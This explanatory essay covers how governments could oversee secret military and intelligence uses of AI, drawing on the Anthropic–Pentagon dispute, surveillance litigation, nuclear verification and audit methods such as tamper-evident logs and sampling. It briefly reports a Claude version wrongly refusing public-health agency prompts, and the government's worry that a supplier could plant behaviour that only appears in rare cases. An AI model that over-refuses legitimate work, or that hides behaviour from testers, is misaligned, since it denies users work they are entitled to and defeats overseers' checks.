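A log records what users asked a model, what it answered and when. Whoever runs the computers can keep one.

If a customer uses a model on the supplier's servers, every prompt reaches the supplier, which can scan it, block the answer or close the account. A customer can negotiate quick deletion of the logs, but the supplier still handles each prompt as it arrives. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

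The Pentagon has used Claude through contractors such as Palantir. Analysts type requests into the contractor's program, which passes them to the model. If the contractor forwards the requests to the supplier's servers, the supplier sees the text but may not know which unit sent it or why. The supplier sees nothing if the contractor runs its own copy of the model. Anthropic worked with the Pentagon in this second way, providing the model to the department or a main contractor for others to run.

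On a classified network, the agency decides who may read the logs. Anthropic lacked access even though the Pentagon had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the logs | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can change |
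|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own servers | The supplier, unless it has agreed to delete them | Every prompt and answer | The model and its filters, at any time |
| A contractor's own copy | The contractor and the agency | Whatever they choose to share | Only the next version |
| A classified network | The agency and its cleared contractors | Whatever the agency chooses to share | Only the next version |

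Even with full logs, a supplier could not always detect a breach. If an analyst asked a model to rank twelve buildings by how many lorries visited them last week, the supplier could not tell from the prompt whether the analyst was planning an air strike or a food delivery.

A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals stay in every copy, whoever runs it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But trained refusals do little to stop a user who leaves out the purpose of a request, as the analyst with the twelve buildings did. The disputed OpenAI document that mentioned "minimal refusal rates" suggests the military also wants fewer refusals.

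### A question to Palantir

A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model can still ask. According to a report in The Hill, cited in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026), a senior Anthropic official contacted a senior Palantir executive after the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro to find out how the military had used Claude. The executive reportedly took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concerns to any industry partner and said it had discussed only "strictly technical matters". Both accounts could be true if the official asked a technical question and the executive misread it.

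Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, later said under oath that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned, in a comment to a software vendor, whether it was proper to use the company's technology in an operation. The court's account of his statement names neither the operation nor the vendor, though it fits the press reports about the raid. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Michael did not point to any attempt to stop the use. Nobody disputes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use, and that he did so before it punished the company.

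Whatever the executive said, Michael listed the question in a memorandum of 2 March among his reasons for concluding that Anthropic had become an unacceptable threat to national security. Any supplier that reads the memorandum has reason to hesitate before asking a contractor what the military did with its model.

### "All lawful uses"

The argument over Anthropic's terms had started months before the raid. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". It wanted the same from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*.

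Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon can already lawfully collect social media posts and gun permits, for example, and an AI model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals.

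On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply chain risk, treating it as too dangerous to use, or treat it as essential and use a law on emergency production to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Congress created the power to make such designations to keep saboteurs out of sensitive government systems, mainly with Russian and Chinese companies in mind. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, but he let the military keep using Claude for up to six months.

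### The case against a vendor's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. There is a serious argument behind the accusation, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Amodei. Pentagon officials also told Axios that Anthropic's two restrictions left too many grey areas to be workable. Michael swore that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

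Anthropic denies seeking any role in approving operations, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It could not have vetoed an operation, because it would not have known about one in time and could not have stopped Claude from working. At most, it could have complained afterwards about a breach of contract or declined to supply its next model.

Limiting a model to "lawful" uses is also a weaker restriction in a secret programme. For two years, the government treated Stellar Wind as lawful based on one lawyer's opinion that few others could read. A company that agrees to "all lawful uses" on a classified network accepts whatever the government's lawyers approve, and will probably never see their reasoning.

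### What Anthropic told the court

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The D.C. Circuit asked both sides how the model works once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, answered that the company could not access Claude on classified systems, could not see how the military used it and had no technical means of changing it. A deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic can update it only by training a new one, which the government tests before using.

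By August the government had largely dropped the claim about secret access. It argued instead that Anthropic might quietly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it. This is a better argument, because a supplier controls the training and tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic depended on whether it trusted the company.

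The facts that helped Anthropic in court also exposed a weakness in its safety policy. To show that it could not sabotage the military, the company had to show that it could not enforce its own restrictions. Lin called them "a purely contractual limit". They still had some value, because the Pentagon's lawyers might have advised against a use that broke the contract, and an official who objected to that use could have cited the contract. But Anthropic depended on the Pentagon to report any breach.

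### Where the lawsuits stand

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It has won in one and lost in the other.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and made a permanent ruling against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misapplied a law about sabotage to a contract dispute. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. She pointed out that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a security risk, Michael had emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

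The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might justify it (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). On 25 September the same two judges upheld the designation, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude posed a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

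The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. The litigation is unfinished:

- Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned three major rulings for the executive since 2018.
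- The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit against Lin's March order. In August that appeal was on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Lin's ruling in favor of Anthropic changed little at the Pentagon. Michael said afterwards that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

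### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI extended its agreement to classified networks on the day Hegseth announced the designation, and said it had secured limits on autonomous killing and on spying on Americans. The Intercept objects that the deal still allows any use the government considers legal. The wording OpenAI published supports this reading, because it bars the military from letting the model direct autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract ties the limits to the rules in force at signing, so a later change of policy would not loosen them.

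OpenAI also said it would detect breaches in ways Anthropic could not. It said it would run the model in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. If the system works as described, OpenAI accepted looser limits than Anthropic wanted but can better see whether the military keeps to them.

The company may still be unable to tell how its model is being used. A filter for mass surveillance has to detect it from individual prompts, and an analyst who asks for summaries of 500 people's messages might be investigating one spy ring or screening a whole neighbourhood. An OpenAI engineer who worked out which it was could not lawfully tell the public, and perhaps could not tell the company's own managers if they lacked clearance, but could go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Outsiders cannot check what the contract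 says about monitoring, because the government blacked out the section on oversight.

### The phone companies' immunity

American phone companies faced similar pressure after the September 2001 attacks, when some of them helped the NSA with warrantless surveillance. Unlike Anthropic, they could see at least part of what they were helping with, because the equipment was in their own buildings. That was how Mark Klein, the AT&T technician, got documents about the locked room in San Francisco.

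AT&T's customers sued the company in January 2006 in *Hepting v. AT&T*, arguing that it had broken privacy laws by letting the NSA copy their communications. The government intervened and claimed the state secrets privilege. AT&T would not say whether it had taken part. Judge Vaughn Walker let the case continue that July, reasoning that public statements by the government and the company had already revealed the general outline of their cooperation.

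Congress ended the case while the appeal was pending. The 2008 surveillance law that created Section 702 also required judges to dismiss such lawsuits if the attorney general certified any of several facts, including that the company had acted on a written assurance that the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president, or that the company had not helped at all.

Congress had in effect written NCND into the statute. If the attorney general said that disclosure would harm national security, the judge had to read the certification in private and could not reveal which ground the certification relied on, so a dismissal did not show whether the company had handed over its customers' messages.

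Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases in June 2009. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012. Supporters of the immunity reasonably argued that a company given a written government assurance in an emergency cannot easily check it, and that the government should answer for its own programme. But the customers who sued the NSA itself, in *Jewel*, lost because government secrecy kept them from establishing standing. No court ruled on whether the companies' cooperation had been legal.

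Joseph Nacchio, the former head of the phone company Qwest, said that Qwest had refused the NSA's request for customer records because the agency had no warrant. He also claimed that the government had retaliated by withholding contracts. He made the retaliation claim while defending himself against charges of insider trading. A jury convicted him, and no court established that the claim was true. Anthropic's case is much better documented, because the president and Hegseth announced the punishment themselves.

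### What a supplier can vouch for

A supplier can tell an overseer about what it controls, including which model it delivered and when, how it trained and tested the model, which requests the model should refuse, and what the contract permits. It can also say exactly what it can see of the model's use, as Anthropic did in April.

A supplier cannot vouch for how its model is used on a classified network. In February 2026 Anthropic told Fortune that government agencies, including the Pentagon, were using Claude "in line with our Usage Policy", but by its own later account it had no direct way of knowing this. Amodei also told the Pentagon that he knew of no case of Anthropic's restrictions obstructing a military operation. He would have known only if someone had complained. When a supplier says it knows of no misuse, overseers should ask whether it had any way to find out.

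Secrecy rules may prevent a supplier from sharing even what it knows, as Britain's did when Apple received its secret notice. A supplier may also keep quiet for financial reasons. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Axios reported in February. The designation was a larger financial threat because it frightened other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

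Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A company that wants to remain one of those vendors has a commercial reason not to ask how the military uses its model, and a stronger one not to report what it learns.

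Commercial interests sometimes push a company to be open instead. Anthropic's lawsuit produced the most detailed public account so far of how Claude runs on military systems, because the company needed those facts to defend itself. When it prepared to sell shares in autumn 2026, it warned investors that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, but what the company owes them is an account of risks to the business, and it can describe those fully without knowing how the military has used its model.

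## How could secret uses of AI be checked without being published?

A supplier cannot see how an agency uses its model on a classified network, so somebody inside the state has to check. Most of the methods come from ordinary auditing. They suit secret programmes because an overseer with security clearance can read the records while the agency still refuses to answer the public.

States have a harder time checking each other, because no government will show a rival its targeting software. Arms inspectors had the same problem with nuclear warheads and partly solved it.

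### A register that overseers can open

An agency could keep a complete list of its AI systems and let inspectors and committee staff read it at any time. Each entry would give the model and version, the network it runs on, the unit that uses it, its purpose and the official who approved it. Overseers could then find programmes they didn't know to ask about, which Pozen calls deep secrets.

A register shows only which systems an agency admits to having. New Zealand's intelligence agencies were still building their registers when Horsley reviewed the agencies, and Pentagon officials think their count of 378 AI uses is too low.

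Auditors can estimate how many AI uses are missing from the register by compiling a second list from other records. Suppose they search purchase orders and software licences and find 100 AI tools, of which 80 are on the register. The register then probably lists about 80% of all uses, so if it has 378 entries, there are roughly 470 uses in all. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. The method assumes that being on one list makes a tool no more likely to be on the other. A tool that officials have deliberately hidden will be missing from both, so the estimate is least reliable for the tools an overseer would most want to find.

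The agency can reduce accidental omissions by setting its classified network to block unregistered models, so that staff who forget to register a tool find that it doesn't work. This would still miss an AI feature added to an already approved program, such as through an update to mapping software.

Officials will reasonably object that a complete list would help any spy who obtained it. An agency could reduce that risk by recording who opens each entry and by putting the most sensitive entries in an annex for a few named inspectors. But those inspectors must include people whose job is to challenge what they read. For Stellar Wind's first ten months, even the NSA's own inspector general had no access to the program.

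### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

The register lists systems. To find out what people did with them, an inspector needs the logs, and needs to know that nobody has edited them. A digital fingerprint can establish this without the logs ever leaving the agency:

1. At the end of each hour, the system runs that hour's entries through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters.
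2. It sends the string to someone outside the agency, such as a court or the inspector's office.
3. Later, an inspector runs the same calculation on the agency's copy of the log. If anyone has changed even one letter, the two strings will not match.

The outside body learns nothing about the entries, because nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The agency should add random characters to each entry before generating the string, or someone could guess a short entry and test the guess. As with NCND, the signal should be the same whatever has happened, so the agency should send a string every hour even if nobody has used the system. Otherwise, a sudden burst of deposits would reveal that an operation was under way.

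If each string also depends on the one before it, deleting a whole hour of entries breaks the chain. Arranging the entries in a tree lets an inspector check one entry out of a million against the deposited string using about 20 other short strings. An inspector cleared for only one programme could then verify its entries without reading other programmes' entries.

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody altered the log after the deposit, but not that the entries were true or complete. If an officer types "logistics" as the purpose of a targeting query, the false entry will still match its fingerprint. A fingerprint would not have helped in the Agent X case either, because MI5 had no notes of its officer's calls. The software should therefore write the log itself, including the full prompt and answer, and leave the user as little as possible to fill in.

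### How many entries to check

A busy system might log a million uses a year, far too many to read, but a small random sample can be enough to detect violations. If 1% of logged uses break a rule, each randomly chosen entry has a 99% chance of being compliant, and the chance that 299 entries are all compliant is 0.99^299, or about 5%. Checking 299 entries therefore gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The size of the log hardly affects this result, as long as the log is much larger than the sample.

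| Share of logged uses that break the rule | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At half an hour each, 299 checks would take one inspector about 150 hours, or roughly a month of work. Even a small office could spare that much time for the most worrying systems it oversees.

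An inspection that finds no violations can still miss many. If an inspector finds nothing wrong in 299 checks, the true rate is probably below 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 violations in a million uses. These figures also assume that the inspector recognises every violation they check. If half of violations look compliant in the records, the chance of finding at least one when the true rate is 1% falls from 95% to 78%, and the inspector would need 598 checks to bring it back to 95%.

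Random sampling can reveal recurring problems but is likely to miss a single disaster. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, and a random sample of 299 would have had about a 2% chance of including the school in Minab. Inspectors should therefore read the log for every strike that reportedly killed civilians and every case in which a user overrode a warning, and randomly sample the rest.

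The inspector must also be the one who chooses which entries to read, and must choose only after the agency has deposited its fingerprints. Otherwise staff could alter the entries they knew the inspector would read.

### Uses that never reached the log

Inspectors can't find unlawful uses of a model by checking a log that omits them. Suppose an agency logs 10,000 uses, all lawful, and another 500 unlawful uses go unrecorded. The true violation rate is almost 5%, but an inspector who checks 299 entries will find no violations, and neither will one who reads all 10,000.

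Accountants check that ledger entries are real by tracing them to receipts, and they find missing entries by starting from the receipts and looking for each one in the ledger. An inspector can likewise look for unlogged uses of AI by starting from what the agency did. She would pick strikes, arrests or watchlist entries at random, read the files, and check whether each sign of an AI system's work has a matching entry in the log. If 1% of strikes relied on an unlogged use that left a visible trace in the file, an inspector who read 299 strike files would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

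Some uses leave no such trace. For example, an analyst can read a model's answer on the screen and write up the conclusion in her own words.

Inspectors can also meter the hardware and compare the readings with the logs. If a server's chips were busy for 20 hours and its log accounts for only 14, the agency has to explain the other six. This works only for machines the inspectors know about, and a small model can run on a laptop. To find other systems, they have to rely on staff, by interviewing them privately and giving them a safe way to report a system that is not on the register.

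### What the public could learn

Even if an agency will not publish anything, its overseers could, for example, publish the number of AI systems in bands. Bands with boundaries that double (100–199, 200–399, 400–799) would work better than those companies use for surveillance orders, because the count would move up a band whenever it doubled. The public would notice rapid growth without learning the exact figure.

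A published band proves nothing unless someone independent has checked the count behind it. It can also reveal more than officials intend. If an adversary knows that an agency bought only one new system this year and the published count moves up a band, they can work out the exact total. A count can also leave out the most important uses, as the early surveillance statistics left out the FBI's searches.

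Agencies could also publish the full record later. British departments normally send their records to the National Archives after 20 years, with wide exceptions for intelligence, and most American classified records become due for automatic declassification after 25. Those periods may suit records about informers, but they are far too long for a language model that an agency will replace within a year or two. A rule could instead require agencies to release a description of each system a fixed time after retiring it, withholding only what still applies to its successor.

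Releasing a classified report after a delay lets outsiders check how honest its earlier public summary was, as happened with the Stellar Wind report. Officials who expect the release may also write more carefully. But it comes too late to help people the system has already harmed, and governments miss deadlines, as the administration did with the surveillance court's opinion of March 2026. An inspector can at least guard against later rewriting by publishing a digital fingerprint of each paragraph of the classified report on the day the summary appears. When the government releases a paragraph, anyone can then check that it is the original.

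### Ships that might carry nuclear weapons

None of this helps a foreign government, which has no cleared inspectors inside the agency. The closest precedent for its situation is a dispute over American warships.

From the late 1950s, the US Navy refused to confirm or deny that any particular ship was carrying nuclear weapons. An enemy had to treat every ship as possibly nuclear-armed, and allies whose voters disliked nuclear weapons could let the ships in without asking. Japan, which bans such weapons from its territory, did this for decades. In 2010, a panel appointed by its foreign minister concluded that earlier governments had tacitly let nuclear-armed American ships call at Japanese ports.

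New Zealand's Labour government, elected in July 1984, had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The United States proposed a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan, which could carry nuclear anti-submarine weapons, but would not say whether any were on board. New Zealand could not be sure that the ship carried no nuclear weapons, so it refused the visit in February 1985. The next year, the United States suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand.

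A 1987 law made the ban permanent. It lets the prime minister admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that the ship will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device. The visiting navy does not have to say anything, since the prime minister can rely on New Zealand's own information and advice. But approving a visit would still have revealed that the ship carried no nuclear weapons, and the United States stayed away.

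The quarrel faded after 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered short-range nuclear weapons off American surface ships and attack submarines. The Navy still would not say whether a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, but its general policy made the answer easy to guess. In November 2016 the destroyer USS Sampson became the first American warship to visit New Zealand in more than thirty years.

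Nobody had found a way to inspect the ships for nuclear weapons. The United States instead moved the weapons ashore and announced the change in general terms. A government could make a similar announcement about AI, for example that its forces never let a model launch an attack without human approval, while still refusing to discuss individual operations. Other states would have to take its word for this. They had more reason to believe President George H. W. Bush, because keeping the weapons ashore was also meant to get the Soviet Union to do the same, and spies and satellites could watch the bases.

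### A red light or a green light

Plutonium and uranium give off radiation, which makes it possible to check a warhead directly. In July 1989, American scientists placed a detector over a missile launcher on the Soviet cruiser Slava and confirmed that the launcher held a nuclear warhead. But a detailed radiation reading can also reveal the warhead's design. Few governments would let a rival collect one, and nuclear-armed states that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty must not help others to build a bomb.

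An information barrier solves this by putting a machine between the inspector and the measurement. The detector sends its reading to a sealed box, which applies a test that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium. The box then shows a green light for yes or a red one for no, and deletes the reading.

Britain and Norway began working on such a device in 2007. Two years later, they swapped roles in an exercise in Norway, with Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed country dismantling a bomb and the British playing inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. A second exercise, held in Britain in December 2010, tested how the host's security measures affected the inspectors' confidence in what they had seen.

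The host fears that the box will store the reading, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green. The usual solution is for the two sides to design the box together from simple parts and build several copies. The inspectors then pick one at random to use and others to take apart. The host will be caught if it rigs every copy, and if it rigs only one in ten, there is just a 10% chance that the inspectors will use that one.

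Even a perfect box can check only the object in front of it. It cannot detect a warhead that the host has left in another building, just as a log cannot show a use that nobody logged. No arms treaty has yet used such a device on warheads. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons until February 2026, allowed a more modest check, in which one side could use a neutron detector to test an object that the other had declared non-nuclear. This checked the denial without exposing any secret, because a non-nuclear object has no nuclear weapon design to reveal.

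### What software lacks

The idea of agreeing on one question to check and hiding everything else applies quite well to AI, but most of the physical facts that made it work for warheads don't hold for AI.

AI models are harder to inspect than nuclear warheads, which need rare material, sit in one place and give off radiation. A model is a file, so an army could delete its targeting model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on another drive. Inspectors also can't tell what a model is for by examining it, because the same language model can summarise maintenance reports and rank buildings to bomb. From the outside, a drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one flown remotely by a human pilot.

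Researchers who want to verify AI agreements have therefore turned to the chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

### Counting chips instead of warheads

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest plan of this kind. Inspectors would first check that a state has accurately described its declared uses of AI chips, then check that it has no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres.

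Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- Security features built into the chips could record what the chips do.
- Devices on the cables between chips could intercept the data they exchange and compare it with the declared use.
- Sensors could measure such things as power use, to check that the declared work adds up to the total.
- Staff could report violations through protected channels.
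- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could spy, as they already do.

The first three would confidentially analyse what they collect, much as an information barrier does. They need the most work, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. The last three could start almost at once, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

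A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will hide a data centre, so the whole system is about 30% effective.

The plan also deals with refusals to answer, which could keep inspectors from ever seeing a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest responding as nuclear inspectors can, by presuming that an uncooperative state is breaking the rules or by treating the refusal as a violation in its own right. A government that joined such an agreement would give up NCND towards the inspectors for everything the agreement covered.

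### Does any of this cover military AI?

Baker and colleagues offer only slight help with checking secret uses of AI. They list about eight kinds of rule that their methods could help verify, including a limit on advanced models that developers have specialised for military purposes. They do not develop this example further, and they warn that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military tasks.

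The plan covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of advanced chips running for months. Finding targets takes far less computing. In published tests, Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model, can process about 60,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second on one eight-chip server. If each of the 13,000 targets in Iran had a file of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, a rough calculation suggests the server could read all the files in a little over half an hour. A bigger model would be slower, and analysts would ask many questions about each file, but the work would still be thousands of times too small for the plan to cover.

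Baker and colleagues think that two of their six methods, the ones inside the chips and on the cables, might also detect small-scale uses. The power sensors probably would not, since a small job's power use could fall within their margin of error. A small job also involves fewer people who might talk. But a military would have to let a rival help design devices for its classified data centres, and it is hard to imagine the Pentagon or the Chinese army agreeing to this for the computers they use to plan strikes.

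Governments would more likely ask for an exemption, and nuclear inspections provide a precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections under a standard agreement that lets them withdraw nuclear material from routine checks to fuel submarines. A similar exemption for military data centres would let a state train a forbidden AI model in one.

A treaty could limit the building of the largest military models, because training one takes thousands of chips for months. It could do very little about how soldiers use a model once it exists.

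### Proving which model answered

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, which resembles an information barrier for software. Built with researchers at two universities and the company StarkWare, it produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast companies develop AI. FlashProve is a tool for checking developers, but an overseer of secret programmes could also use it.

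The operator commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For each reply, the software then produces a proof that the committed model generated it. This is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else, so the weights stay secret.

This would close one gap in the logs an inspector reviews. After a mistaken strike, an agency could not falsely claim that the model had given a different answer, or that an approved model had produced a score that came from an untested one.

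Proving an AI's replies takes a lot of computing, but not too much for a few important uses. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving a reply takes about 72 times as much chip time as generating it, and about 94 times at the heaviest load in the tests. One chip can prove about 110 tokens a second, so it would need about two weeks to prove the 130 million tokens in the imaginary target files. Checking a proof for a request of about a thousand tokens takes 17 seconds.

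FlashProve is also still a prototype. The team tested it on a single model, and Pogorelec notes that it does not guarantee that its paper, its formally verified protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Even a flawless proof does not show why an officer asked the question or what he did with the answer. A unit that wants to hide its use of a model can also run it without producing proofs.

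### Examiners who work inside

An overseer who works on site may notice things that logs don't record. AI companies have begun to try this. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks.

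Anthropic says it cannot publish everything about its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Intelligence agencies give the same reason for withholding information about their own work. Anthropic's approach is to show the withheld information to outsiders it trusts and let them publish their conclusions.

The company can demand redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them, but it cannot veto what METR publishes. METR may disclose that the company has removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

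The first big test came within weeks, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had the right to disclose them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

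An earlier review had terms that look much worse. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access leads to more redaction, so an honest statement about the redactions matters more.

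Intelligence inspectors could easily copy that statement. Readers of Horsley's public summary can't tell whether his favourable findings rest on what he left out, and one sentence could tell them without describing any of it. If one report said "nothing important removed" and the next could not, the second would reveal more, as officials might point out, but an adversary would learn only that an intelligence inspector had found something secret.

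Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many friends at AI companies, and no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges the social ties. The point about power is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The equivalent in a military headquarters would be an inspector whom the commander could not remove and whose inquiries the Secretary of Defense could not stop. American law does not give the Pentagon's inspector general that protection.

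Funding is also a problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic plans to propose ways governments could support such evaluators by 15 December.

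These examiners will not find out how the armed forces use Claude, because they can see at most what the company sees. They could check whether the company trained and tested a model as it told the Pentagon, which would be useful to a government inspector.

### The Manchester Compact

The British government wants an international agreement on some of the same ideas. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that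 AI is a force for good, "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

The announcement does not mention military or intelligence uses. It requires developers to disclose information and governments to receive it. If an army misused a model that its developer had tested and described perfectly, nobody would have violated the second or third aim. An agency that trains its own model might count as a developer, but the announcement does not say so.

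The proposal is at an early stage, and details may change. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China, and both would probably resist any clause that let foreigners look at their military systems.

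Governments might find it easier to accept a duty to let their own overseers inspect secret AI systems. Each government could promise to keep a register of its military and intelligence AI, and to let a domestic oversight body with security clearance read both the register and the systems' logs. Rival governments would learn nothing about the systems, but they also could not tell whether the register was complete or whether the body was doing its job. They could still read the law that created the body and check whether its seats were filled.
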